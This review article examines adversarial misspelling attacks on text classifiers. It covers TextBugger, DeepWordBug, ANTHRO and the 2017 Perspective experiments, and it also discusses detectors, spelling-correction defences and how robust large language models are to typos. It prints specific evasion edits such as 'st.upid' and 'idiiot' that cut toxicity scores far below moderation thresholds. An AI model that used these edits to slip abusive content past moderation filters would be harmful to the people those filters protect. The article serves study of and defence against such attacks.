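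## Can a deliberate misspelling be told from an honest one?

A spelling corrector treats deliberate and honest misspellings alike. Blocking attackers from a website is harder, because it requires working out whether the writer meant to mislead a model. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) attacked a classifier that correctly labelled "the acting is amateurish" as negative. Changing the last word to *amateirish* switched the label to positive, with 82% confidence. But *i* is next to *u* on the keyboard, so an honest reviewer could easily make the same typo.

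### Most flagged comments are honest

Suppose, for illustration, that a site receives a million comments, that attackers have altered 1% of them, and that a spelling checker flags 95% of the altered comments and 20% of the honest ones. It flags those honest comments because they contain a typo, a name, slang or a dialect word that isn't in its dictionary.

| | Attacked | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 10,000 | 990,000 |
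| Flagged | 9,500 | 198,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 207,500 flagged comments are attacks. A flag raises the probability that a comment is an attack from 1% to about 4.6%, but a moderator who removed every flagged comment would remove about 21 honest ones for each attack.

The share of flags that are right depends mostly on how common attacks are and how often the checker flags honest comments. If attackers had altered 10% of the comments, about 35% of the flags would be right. If attacks stayed at 1%, the checker would have to flag fewer than 1% of honest comments for half of its flags to be right. Catching the last 5% of attacks would barely raise the share.

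A false-alarm rate of 20% is not extreme for informal writing. In *Misspelling Semantics in Thai* (Nakwijit and Purver, 2022), native speakers examined 3,000 sentences from Thai social media and found at least one misspelling in 32.4% of them. The paper also cites a 2006 study in which more than 70% of English web documents contained misspellings.

### Deliberate misspellings that aren't attacks

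The annotators classed up to 86% of the misspellings in the Thai sample as intentional. They used a broad definition, which covered any misspelling that added meaning or emotion, changed the effort of typing the word, or was not a common mistake. People repeated letters for emphasis, changed vowels to soften an offensive word, or used a spelling that marked them as members of a group. The annotators agreed only moderately about which misspellings were intentional, even though they were judging their own language.

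A site therefore has to distinguish attacks from innocent misspellings, which may be accidental or expressive. Expressive misspellings are also a problem for spelling correctors, which may remove something the writer wanted to keep. *A Methodology for Generative Spelling Correction via Natural Spelling Errors Emulation* (2023) aims to correct only unintentional errors and leave dialect, colloquial forms and abbreviations alone. But it says that automatically distinguishing intentional misspellings from unintentional ones "seems nearly impossible", because no strict rules describe how people misspell on purpose.

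### Clues beyond the spelling

An attacker's errors should fall on the words that determine the label, whereas a typist's can fall anywhere. *TextShield* (2023) derives this from how gradient-based attacks work, since they change a word more when the model's output responds more strongly to it.

This clue could help a lot. Suppose the misspelling falls on a decisive word in 90% of the flagged attacks but only 10% of the flagged honest comments. Keeping only those comments would leave 8,550 attacks and 19,800 honest comments, so 30% of the remaining flags would be right instead of 4.6%. The 10% may be too low, though, because Nakwijit and Purver found that intentional misspellings were mostly of words that express sentiment, the same words an attacker would choose against a sentiment classifier.

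Another clue is the type of edit. A typist rarely puts a Cyrillic letter in an English word or a full stop in the middle of one. Asthana and colleagues built a detector that uses such clues, including punctuation, capitals and characters outside the basic English set, along with measures of awkward phrasing and the target model's outputs and gradients. They tested it on texts from DeepWordBug, TextBugger, HotFlip, Pruthi's attack and several others, including some that replace whole words. For attacks on RoBERTa, the best version's balanced accuracy, which gives attacked and clean texts equal weight, ranged from 90.5% to 97.3% across six datasets.

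The third clue is how much the model's output changes after correction. Let F be the model's confidence in the label it gave the original text x, and x′ the corrected text. The system would flag x if F(x) − F(x′) exceeds some threshold. However, an honest typo can exceed the threshold too. The swap that turns *beautiful* into *beuatiful* changes the label of Pruthi's film review whether an attacker or a careless typist makes it. A large change shows that the misspelling affects the model's output, but not whether it was deliberate. A site that needs only the right label can correct the word without knowing this.

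### How often detectors raise false alarms

In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) tested a related method on DeepWordBug. Their detector finds the 20 words with the largest gradients, hides each in turn, and measures how much the vector for the whole text changes. A small network then classifies the text from the pattern of these changes. The detector was right 89.5% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the dataset and model.

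The detector does not seem to work by finding the misspelt words. For DeepWordBug, ranking those words more accurately was not associated with better detection (correlation −0.10). On IMDB reviews, hiding randomly chosen words still gave an accuracy of about 93%, possibly because DeepWordBug misspells so many words that a random selection includes several.

Tuck and Verma used equal numbers of attacked and clean texts, and included only attacks that had fooled the model. Accuracy on such a test is a poor guide to how many flags would be correct on a real site. If 1% of comments were attacks, and this detector and Asthana's missed attacks at the same rate as they wrongly flagged clean texts, only about 8% to 27% of the flagged comments would be attacks at the accuracies given above.

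*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) gives results on unmodified texts, which can be used to calculate false-alarm rates for three published detectors. All three were built to detect attacks that replace whole words. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the model's confidence drops. WDR removes words one at a time and looks for unusual changes in the output. UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance to the model's input and checks whether the label changes. For each dataset, the table averages the rates over three classifiers.

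| Unmodified texts | FGWS | WDR | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| IMDB | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 16% | 34% | 25% |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 26% | 37% | 33% |

The rates for individual classifiers ranged from 8% to 51%. The classifier with the highest rate labelled only 56% of the SST-2 reviews correctly. Excluding it lowers the figures in the last row to 13%, 34% and 29%.

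A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduced a detector called FGWS and reports its results against several attacks at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. Across these tests, FGWS caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of attacked IMDB reviews and between 31.7% and 67.2% of attacked SST-2 reviews. If 1% of texts were attacks, a detector that caught 90% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate would still be wrong about slightly more than half of the texts it flagged.

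No one appears to have published a test of any such detector on honest typos in decisive words. The clean texts in these experiments probably contain some typos, since many are tweets, comments and reviews, but the overall scores don't show how the detectors handled them.

### Misspellings collected from people who wrote them

Checking for unusual edits works only if attackers use edits that people rarely make. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) built an attack called ANTHRO, described in *Perturbations in the Wild*, that uses spellings people had already written. They collected over 600,000 altered spellings from 18.3 million texts, including tweets, search queries, and comments from Wikipedia, Reddit and news sites. Much of the text was abusive, which made it a useful source because people often disguise offensive words.

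An adapted version of Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames by sound, matches each spelling to the intended word. Standard Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar sounds sharing a digit. *Smith* and *Smyth* both become S530. The adapted version also reads *0* as *o* and *@* as *a*, and can keep more letters at the start of the word. With two letters kept, *democrats* and *demokRATs* share the code DE5263, and *dirty* and *dirrrty* share DI630.

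Words that sound alike can have different meanings, so the method also limits the edit distance. At a limit of 1, which Le and colleagues used in their attack, it accepts *demokRATs* (ignoring capitals) but rejects *dirrrty*, which has two extra letters. ANTHRO ranks the words in a text by importance, as TextBugger does, tries the collected spellings of each important word, and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most.

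They compared ANTHRO with TextBugger, DeepWordBug and VIPER, an attack that adds accents to letters. Their version of DeepWordBug used look-alike characters instead of ordinary misspellings, so its results don't apply to the attack Gao and colleagues tested. The table gives average success rates on three sets of abusive comments. "Cleaned" means a program removed accents, replaced look-alikes and then ran the spelling corrector NeuSpell. The last column gives the share of each attack's misspellings of offensive words that also appeared in a separate collection of 34 million news comments.

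| Attack | BERT | BERT, cleaned | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, cleaned | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% | 7.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 2% | 44% | 2% | 0.3% |
| VIPER | 7% | 11% | 100% | 11% | 0.1% |

Cleaning almost eliminated the two attacks that rely on unusual characters, though VIPER had little effect on BERT even before cleaning, because this version of BERT removes accents itself. The spelling corrector was much less effective, lowering TextBugger's success rate by about 15 percentage points on average and ANTHRO's by about 7. An attack that combined TextBugger's and ANTHRO's misspellings succeeded 83% of the time against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa, even after cleaning.

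Le and colleagues argue that people's spellings are too varied for correctors that rely on fixed lists and edit-distance limits. They give repeated letters as an example, but ANTHRO's own edit-distance limit of 1 allows only one extra letter. Capitals may explain more of its advantage. ANTHRO did better than TextBugger only against RoBERTa, which distinguishes capitals from lowercase letters. TextBugger did better against this version of BERT, both before and after cleaning, and this version ignores capitals. Converting text to lowercase might therefore remove much of ANTHRO's advantage.

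People also found ANTHRO's texts more natural. Le and colleagues showed them pairs of comments, one altered by each attack, and asked which kept the original meaning better and which a human was more likely to have written. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means always preferring ANTHRO, online workers averaged 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for human authorship, and professional annotators averaged 0.75 and 0.70.

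The judges thought ANTHRO's *faiilure* looked more like a real typo than TextBugger's *faioure*. Some searched Reddit to see whether anyone used a spelling. They also considered which word had been changed, and found it believable that a person would write *mor0ns* but not that a person would turn *edited* into *ewited*.

A misspelling can look convincingly human and still be deliberate. A typist is less likely to hit the zero in *mor0ns* by accident than a neighbouring letter, and the writer may well have wanted to get past a filter. The judges were separating people from programs, not attackers from careless typists. ANTHRO's collection doesn't separate the latter two either, since it accepts any spelling with the right sound and edit distance.

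### What readers notice

In TextBugger's user study, people marked 30% of the attack's errors and 38% of the writers' own. The attack's errors made up 65.5% of all errors but only about 60% of those marked, so a mark was no evidence that an attacker had made the error. Inserted spaces were the easiest edits to notice. Readers often spotted a *0* in place of *o*, but seldom a *1* in place of *l*.

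The participants were not asked who had made each error. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) came closer to asking this in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*. They showed people short film reviews, some original and some altered by one of four attacks, and asked them to rate each from 1 (certainly written by a human without alteration) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). Three of the attacks replace whole words. The fourth, Pruthi's, changes characters, so only its results bear directly on misspellings.

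Reviews with Pruthi's misspellings averaged a rating of 2.55, compared with 2.05 for the originals. People gave 30% of the misspelt reviews a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 17% of the originals. The difference is statistically significant but too small to identify attacks. If 1% of reviews were misspelt this way and moderators removed everything they rated 4 or 5, fewer than 2% of the removals would be correct.

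Readers also disagreed with one another, more about the misspelt reviews than the originals. The misspelt reviews scored 0.64 and the originals 0.50 on a scale from 0, where all three readers chose the same rating, to 1.33, the greatest possible disagreement.

Warning people that most of the reviews were altered didn't make them much better at picking out the misspelt ones. In a smaller survey with this warning, people rated 32% of the misspelt reviews 4 or 5, compared with 30% without it. They gave those ratings to 26% of the originals, up from 17%. The warning seems to have added mostly false alarms, although the smaller sample makes the size of this effect uncertain.

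These findings apply best to misspellings that resemble typos, such as *gaced* for *graced*. They don't show how readers would react to look-alike letters or inserted punctuation. Tonni and colleagues also asked about changes made by a computer, so a reader who thought a person had misspelt a word on purpose could reasonably have chosen a low rating.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

The false-alarm rates above are averages over many writers, so we can't tell from them whether detectors flag language learners, dyslexic writers or dialect speakers more often. But a checker that flags any unknown word will flag people more often if they make more spelling errors or use more words that its dictionary lacks. If one person misspells 1% of words and another 5%, and errors are independent, a 20-word comment by the first person has an 18% chance of containing a misspelling, and one by the second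 has a 64% chance.

In the data that Shi and colleagues used for their typing simulator, people aged 67 to 89 and people with Parkinson's disease made about five times as many errors as young adults when no one could correct their typing. Nakwijit and Purver name limited proficiency in a language as another cause of misspellings, which would affect learners. They also describe spellings that belong to a dialect or social group, including a Thai style called Skoy, which uses unusual tone marks and elaborate characters. A detector that treats unusual characters as a sign of attack could flag Skoy even when the spellings are intentional and harmless.

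How much a flag harms these writers depends on what happens next. Rusert points out that if a site sends flagged texts to human moderators, false alarms greatly increase their work. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, argue against rejecting suspicious texts automatically, partly because of false alarms. For public platforms such as Wikipedia, they propose suggesting a small correction instead. An honest writer could then fix a typo and still post the text.

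## What do misspellings do to toxicity scores?

News sites and forums receive more comments than their moderators can read, so many use software to pick out the ones that need attention. For most of the past decade, the best-known such tool was Perspective, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Gil and colleagues attacked it with their distilled version of HotFlip. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

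Perspective gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1, often shown as a percentage. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. To train the first model, Google and Jigsaw collected millions of comments from publishers and had panels of ten people rate each one on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". The model learned to predict these ratings from the text alone.

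### From a score to a decision

Perspective's documentation, quoted in a discussion on GitHub, describes the score as the probability that a reader would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this reading because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.8 is right for such a collection, the odds that the comment is toxic are 4 to 1. On a site where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds fall to 4 × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.21 to 1, which is a probability of about 17%.

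The score matters because a site compares it with a threshold. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to commenting software for news organisations, gives a default of 0.8. If a comment scores higher, the software warns the writer and offers a chance to change it. The new version appears on the site as normal if it scores below the threshold, and otherwise goes to a moderator. According to VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, Jigsaw said that most users, including The New York Times, set thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9.

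Under Coral's default setting, a comment still goes to a moderator if a misspelling lowers its score from 98% to 90%, but it appears on the site if the misspelling lowers its score from 84% to 20%. The second drop also reduces the odds more, by a factor of 21 compared with about 5 for the first.

Coral's warning is meant to make people reconsider, but an attacker can also learn from it that the current spelling has failed and try another. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against fully automated moderation because the models made too many errors, and suggested that moderators use the scores to choose what to review. But a misspelled comment with a low score may never reach those moderators unless another reader reports it.

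### Nine phrases in February 2017

On 24 February 2017, soon after Perspective's launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, altered nine example phrases from Perspective's website. They had no access to the model, so they tried different changes to the offensive words until the toxicity score fell a long way.

| Original words | Altered words | Score before | Score after |
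|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | idiiot | 84% | 20% |
| stupid | st.upid | 86% | 2% |
| idiots, uneducated | i.diots, un.educated | 90% | 15% |
| idiots, nationalists, lies | idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 80% | 17% |
| stupid, ignorant | st.upid, ig.norant | 91% | 11% |
| stupid | stuipd | 89% | 17% |
| idiots | id.iots | 90% | 12% |
| moron | mo.ron | 80% | 13% |
| screw | s c r e w | 79% | 17% |

Misspelling the phrases lowered their average toxicity score from 0.85 to 0.14. All nine started above a threshold of 0.7 and ended far below it. Only one of the original phrases clearly exceeded 0.9, so a site using that threshold would have published most of them even without misspellings.

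An alteration that worked in one phrase usually worked in others. *St.upid* appears twice in the table, as does the doubled *i* in *idiiot*. Hosseini and colleagues point out that an attacker could build a dictionary of altered words and reuse them. One defence they propose is to block users temporarily after several failed attempts, but this would be weaker against someone who had built the dictionary on the public demonstration page and had little need to experiment on the site itself.

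Perspective gave the same score, 34%, to most random strings and misspelt words, as one would expect from a word-level model. But such a model should treat every misspelling of *stupid* the same way, and Hosseini and colleagues found Perspective "somewhat robust" when they altered toxic words at random. Perspective may have learned some common misspellings, or used some information from the letters.

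The experiment shows that small edits could defeat the service, but not how often, because Hosseini and colleagues report the alterations that worked without counting those that failed. Only two of the nine phrases, those with *idiiot* and *stuipd*, rely on changed letters alone. The rest use dots or spaces, which a program could remove before scoring the comment.

### TextBugger and DeepWordBug on Wikipedia comments

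Li and colleagues measured attack success rates on a larger set of comments, with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic ones. The comments came from Wikipedia discussions, via a public machine-learning competition on Kaggle, and averaged 55 words. The researchers attacked five classifiers with TextBugger and DeepWordBug, then repeated the test after running the altered comments through Microsoft's spelling corrector. The table gives the success rates.

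| Classifier | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, corrected | TextBugger | TextBugger, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 33.5% | 16.5% | 60.1% | 35.6% |
| IBM | 9.1% | 4.3% | 61.8% | 14.8% |
| Facebook fastText | 31.8% | 13.9% | 58.2% | 29.0% |
| ParallelDots | 79.3% | 35.1% | 82.1% | 40.3% |
| Aylien | 53.1% | 30.4% | 68.4% | 42.7% |

TextBugger's attack on Perspective changed 5.6% of the words on average, or about three per comment. In one example, a blocked Wikipedia user complained about being unable to edit. Swapping two letters in one swear word, replacing a letter in another and changing *hell* to *helled* lowered the comment's toxicity score from 92% to 22%.

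Li and colleagues treated that 22% as a 78% score for "non-toxic", so they apparently counted an attack as successful when the toxicity score fell below 50%. Most sites would set a higher threshold, which is easier to get under. If the threshold is 80%, a comment that starts at 92% has to drop just over 12 points instead of more than 42. The 60.1% may therefore understate how often TextBugger could get such comments past a real site.

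Perspective labelled 98.7% of the unaltered comments correctly, compared with 72% to 85% for the other classifiers. It may have trained on some of these Wikipedia comments, which would have given it an advantage, because Jigsaw's *Research* lists them among the data that its team published. Li and colleagues trained the IBM and fastText classifiers themselves. Perspective's high accuracy on ordinary comments gave it little protection against TextBugger, which succeeded about as often against it as against the IBM and fastText classifiers.

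Spelling correction helped less with toxicity scoring than with film reviews, where it cut both attacks' successes by more than half against every product. It reduced TextBugger's success rate by 41% against Perspective and by 38% against Aylien. In both cases, the corrector repaired fewer than 40% of the swapped letters. It may have lacked some of the insults or avoided suggesting them, but Li and colleagues did not test either explanation. A few of the surviving edits replaced whole words, so failures to correct spelling do not account for all of the remaining 35.6%.

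IBM's classifier looks like the most secure of the five against DeepWordBug, but TextBugger succeeded against it 61.8% of the time, so results can depend heavily on the attack. Aylien's figure also calls for caution, because TextBugger changed 32% of the words in those comments, far more than for any other classifier.

Attackers didn't need to query Perspective. Li and colleagues also altered comments to fool three classifiers of their own, then sent the altered comments to Perspective, and between 23% and 38% of them fooled it too. Perspective misjudged only 1.3% of the unaltered comments, so errors on the original texts can explain very little of this, unlike in the test on sentiment services.

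### A model that reads bytes

Jigsaw later built a model without a fixed word list. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a way to handle many languages at once and also to cope with misspellings, emoji and disguised words. It uses a design called Charformer, which, like ByT5, takes text as single bytes (in English, single characters).

BERT's list of word pieces is fixed, whereas Charformer learns which pieces are useful. For each character, it considers the blocks of one, two, three and four characters that contain it. A small network scores the four blocks and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The model then represents character *i* by the weighted average

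x̂ᵢ = P₁ᵢx₁ᵢ + P₂ᵢx₂ᵢ + P₃ᵢx₃ᵢ + P₄ᵢx₄ᵢ,

where x₃ᵢ, for example, is the vector of the three-character block and P₃ᵢ is its weight. It averages the results in pairs to shorten the text, and a transformer reads the shorter sequence.

This removes unknown words, but an edit can still change the blocks that the model forms from the text. Blocks of the same length don't overlap, so an extra character shifts the boundaries of all the later ones. If a text begins with *stupid*, the blocks containing *u* are *u*, *up*, *stu* and *stup*. In *st.upid* they are *u*, *.u*, *upi* and *st.u*. The model reduces this effect by mixing each character with its neighbours before it forms the blocks.

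Lees and colleagues tested a small version of their model on English news comments with disguised letters. They listed readable substitutes for each letter, such as *4* or *@* for *a*, and also allowed vowels to be replaced with asterisks or dropped. A program then made these changes at random, with a probability between 0 and 50% for each letter. At 10%, a six-letter insult has a 47% chance of having at least one letter changed.

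The byte-based model did about as well as the older Perspective model and two subword models on unaltered comments, and better than all three at every level of disguise, though its performance still fell as substitutions increased. When Lees and colleagues trained it further on comments with 30% of the letters disguised, it recovered completely, scoring 86.0. One of the subword models, mT5-small, scored 84.5 after the same training, 2.1 points below its score on clean text.

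These scores are AUC, the percentage chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher toxicity score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is a perfect ranking. AUC doesn't measure whether toxic comments stay above a site's threshold. If disguising the letters lowered every comment's toxicity score by 40 points, the ranking would be unchanged, but many insults would fall below the threshold and appear on the site. The test also used only random edits, not edits chosen to fool the model.

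It is also unclear when English-language users got the new model. Jigsaw launched it on 9 December 2021 for ten languages that Perspective had not previously supported, including Arabic, Korean and Polish. English and German stayed on their older models at first, though developers could request the new one for English as an experimental option. Jigsaw planned to move the remaining languages over time. It now states on its research page that Perspective uses Charformer, but gives no dates for individual languages.

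### What the later audits tested

Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions or publishing a full list of changes. When another group rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. A misspelling that worked in 2017 may therefore have stopped working a few years later, or a new one may have started to work.

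Two later studies of Perspective did not test misspellings, though they could easily be mistaken for evidence on them. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 sentences, most of which express something harmful in polite or indirect language. Perspective's F1 score was 0.08, which is low partly by design, since they had checked in advance that 60% of the sentences scored below 0.5.

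Perspective rated all 18 of their harmless sentences with swear words as toxic. When a model relies this heavily on particular words, an attacker can easily tell which ones to misspell, and doing so may hide the only evidence the model would have used.

*Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, February 2026) tested negation by inserting *not* before offensive words in 800 comments and counting a toxicity score below 0.5 as correct. Perspective scored 0.3% of them correctly. Hosseini and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2017, when changing "you're an idiot" to "you're not an idiot" lowered the score only from 84% to 73%.

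The 0.3% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because adding *not* doesn't always make an abusive comment harmless. Alexiou and Mertoguno acknowledge that some comments still contained other toxic words. More importantly, negation leaves harmless comments with high toxicity scores, whereas misspellings such as *idiiot* give abusive comments low scores.

They also rescored Hosseini's nine original phrases, with small changes such as *it is* for *it's*. The scores ranged from 81% to 97% and averaged 93%, up from 85% in 2017. The model had clearly changed, but they didn't rescore the nine misspelt versions, which would have shown whether it had also learned to recognise *idiiot*. They accessed several of their web references in April 2022, so the scores may be much older than the paper.

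### The end of Perspective and the tools that remain

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service's last day is 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Its stated reasons for closing the service are advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity service.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare other classifiers with Perspective on the same texts, but not to find out how Perspective would score a new misspelling. That would require the model itself, which Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release.

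They also review possible replacements, including Detoxify, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation service, but don't test any of them on misspellings such as *st.upid*. Detoxify is a free classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that judge a text against a written policy, so a site can change the definition of harmful content without retraining the model.

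The evidence is better for OpenAI's service. In tests by Becker and colleagues, DeepWordBug and TextBugger got most hateful texts past it. The rates aren't comparable with Perspective's because the tests used different texts, but the problem persisted after the models of 2017.

### When correction creates an insult

Hosseini and colleagues suggested running a spelling checker before the toxicity classifier. They warned that this might cause more false alarms, but didn't measure whether it did. A corrector that doesn't know a surname may change it into an insult. *Morin* is one letter away from *moron*, and *Fuchs*, a common German surname, is one letter away from an English swear word. A classifier as sensitive to swear words as Perspective would probably then give a polite comment a higher toxicity score.

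Dialect spellings carry a similar risk. *Aks*, a spelling of *ask* that reflects some people's pronunciation, is one substitution away from *ass* but two edits from *ask*, unless the corrector counts swapping adjacent letters as one edit. A corrector that considers word frequency would probably choose *as*, which is also one edit away and much more common than *ass*, but the sentence would still be wrong. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective already flagged African-American English too often. A corrector built around standard spelling could add to those errors.

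Such mistakes would have to be rare for correction to stop more attacks than it creates false alarms. In the earlier example, a site has 10,000 altered comments and 990,000 honest ones, and 20% of the honest ones contain a word the checker doesn't know. If correction lowered the attackers' success rate from 60.1% to 35.6%, as it did for TextBugger against Perspective, it would stop 2,450 more attacks. But it would create about as many false alarms if it turned an unknown word into an insult in just one of every 80 honest comments with unknown words.

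A site could reduce the harm by scoring both the original and the corrected comment. If only the corrected version exceeds the threshold, a moderator could look at the original before the site acts. *Idiiot* would still reach a moderator, and Ms Morin's comment would get a quick check instead of being removed.

In *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German*, Khan, Shahid and Singh (2022) trained a German version of BERT on two collections of social media posts, HASOC 2019 and GermEval 2021. Their attack ranked words by how much attention the model gave them, then swapped, inserted, deleted or replaced letters in the highest-ranked ones. It succeeded on 73.1% of the HASOC posts and 93.5% of the GermEval posts. An attack that replaced whole words succeeded on 4.0% of the HASOC posts and 49.8% of the GermEval posts.

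In one GermEval post insulting someone's intelligence, *mehr* ("more") became *mwhr* and *reicht* ("is enough") became *recht*. An ordinary spelling checker would flag *mwhr* but accept *recht*, because *recht* is a German word meaning "right".

Khan and colleagues then added a corrector that turns each word into a vector based on its spelling. If a word isn't in the classifier's training data but closely resembles one that is, the corrector replaces it with the known word. The corrector reduced the attack's success rate to 9.5% on HASOC and 5.3% on GermEval.

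However, the corrector treats any word missing from the training data as misspelt, and the HASOC training set has only 3,054 posts. Many valid words in the test posts were missing from it, and the corrector replaced some of them with similar-looking ones. Correction brought the attacked posts closer to the originals on GermEval but moved them further away on HASOC. Khan and colleagues don't report how many of the replacements were insults, or how the corrector affected accuracy on unattacked posts.

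Another version of the classifier was trained to abstain when a post looked altered. The attack then succeeded on only 1% of the HASOC posts and 11.1% of the GermEval posts. Abstaining avoids inventing words, but someone else must then decide whether the post is hateful.

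## Do large language models still stumble over misspellings?

Large language models still lose accuracy when their input contains misspellings, though the best ones lose much less than the classifiers in the earlier sections. BERT lost almost seven points on film reviews with one typo in a random word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since replaced by newer models, lost less than one point on exam questions with ten typos per hundred words (Liu, Yang and colleagues, *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, April 2026).

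Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it written by people who misspell words, so their training data includes common typos. They can also use the surrounding text to infer what a misspelt word should be. Zhao and colleagues suggest that exposure to typos in training explains why models cope better with MulTypo's keyboard typos than with cruder ones. This explanation is plausible but untested, since none of the studies below trained a model on text without misspellings. The tokeniser still breaks a misspelt word into odd fragments before the model can use any context.

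### Exam questions with typos

Liu and colleagues used MulTypo to add typos to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They tested two large commercial models and two small ones with 7 and 8 billion parameters:

| Model | No typos | 10 per 100 words | 40 per 100 words | 70 per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 83.9% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |
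| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 68.6% | 65.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2% | 58.7% | 54.0% | 50.1% |

A program also rewrote the questions as beginners in English might write them, imitating speakers of eight languages. GPT-5.2 lost an average of 15.3 points from the rewriting alone, 4.9 from 70 typos per hundred words, and 19.7 from the two together. Some of the loss from rewriting may be due to questions that lack details the model needed. The paper reports that GPT-5.2's combined loss is about 11 points smaller than the sum of the separate losses, but in these figures the difference is only half a point.

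The Llama row looks unreliable. Its score without typos, 69.2%, is identical to Qwen's, and the first ten typos seem to lower it by 10.5 points. In the rewritten questions, the same number of typos lowered Llama's score by only 0.5 to 1.3 points, so the 69.2% may be a copying error.

How much typos hurt a model's performance depends heavily on the task. With 70 typos per hundred words, the models lost about 3 points at choosing a sensible ending to a passage. On school maths problems, the strongest models lost 5 to 7 points and the weakest 18 or 19. GPT-5.2's score for following instructions fell from 78.4% to 52.9%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 74.7% to 55.5%. That test checks answers with fixed rules, such as whether a required word appears. If the required word is misspelt in the prompt, a model can fail the check by copying the misspelling, so part of the fall may come from damaged instructions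 rather than poor understanding.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models in 2025 and also found larger losses on tasks that need reasoning. With ten typos per hundred words, the Qwen3 models judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well as they did without typos. On school maths, their average score fell from about 40 to 27 at the highest typo rate.

In two of the three families, larger models lost less of their score to typos. With ten typos per hundred words, the smallest Gemma 3 model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. For the OLMo 2 models, the loss shrank from 9.5% to under 5%. But the Qwen3 models lost 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%, from smallest to largest. Further training to follow instructions and adding worked examples to the prompt both raised scores, but neither reduced the losses from typos.

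### Languages with other spelling problems

The same typo rate hurt performance more in some languages than in others. Gemma 3 lost 11.9% of its score in Russian, 10.6% in Bengali and 9.7% in Arabic, but only 1.5% in German, and its English score rose by 2.0%. Qwen3 lost 17.5% in Bengali and 5.6% in English. Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to the amount of training text in each language and to the models' familiarity with Latin script. Some of the gap may instead come from the tasks, which weren't the same for every language.

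Japanese typists usually enter sounds in Latin letters, which a program converts into Japanese characters. Swapping the last two letters of *sanka* ("participation") gives *sanak*, which the program turns into two unrelated characters and a stray *k*. In October 2026, *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* tested eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on such errors. Swapped and wrong keys consistently lowered accuracy.

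Three other kinds of error had little effect: choosing the wrong word with the same sound, typing English words in Japanese mode, and using wide versions of Latin letters and digits. But these errors can only occur in certain words. The sound-alike errors came from a fixed list, so many of the 384 questions may have contained little to change.

Arabic has several letters that differ only in their dots, as well as optional vowel marks and many regional spellings. In July 2026, Alajmi and colleagues tested all three on five classifiers related to BERT. These models label tweets as positive or negative and don't generate text, so the results bear only indirectly on large language models. The table gives accuracy:

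| Model | No edits | Vowel marks added | Look-alike letters | Regional spellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% | 97% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% | 80% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% | 65% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% | 64% |
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% | 91% |

MARBERT and XLM-T, which held up best against vowel marks and look-alike characters, were both trained on tweets. This fits the idea that training on messy text helps, although the models differ in other ways too.

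AraBERT's 0% accuracy is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so random edits are unlikely to explain it. The study describes its character edits as tailored to each model, which probably means it kept edits that changed the label. Adversarial training raised AraBERT's accuracy to only 22.6% with vowel marks and 20.9% with look-alikes. Changing a dot can turn one Arabic word into another, so some edited tweets may have changed meaning.

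### How a model reassembles a broken word

A language model processes its input in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention carries information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers can examine these vectors to see whether a word's fragments come to represent the whole word.

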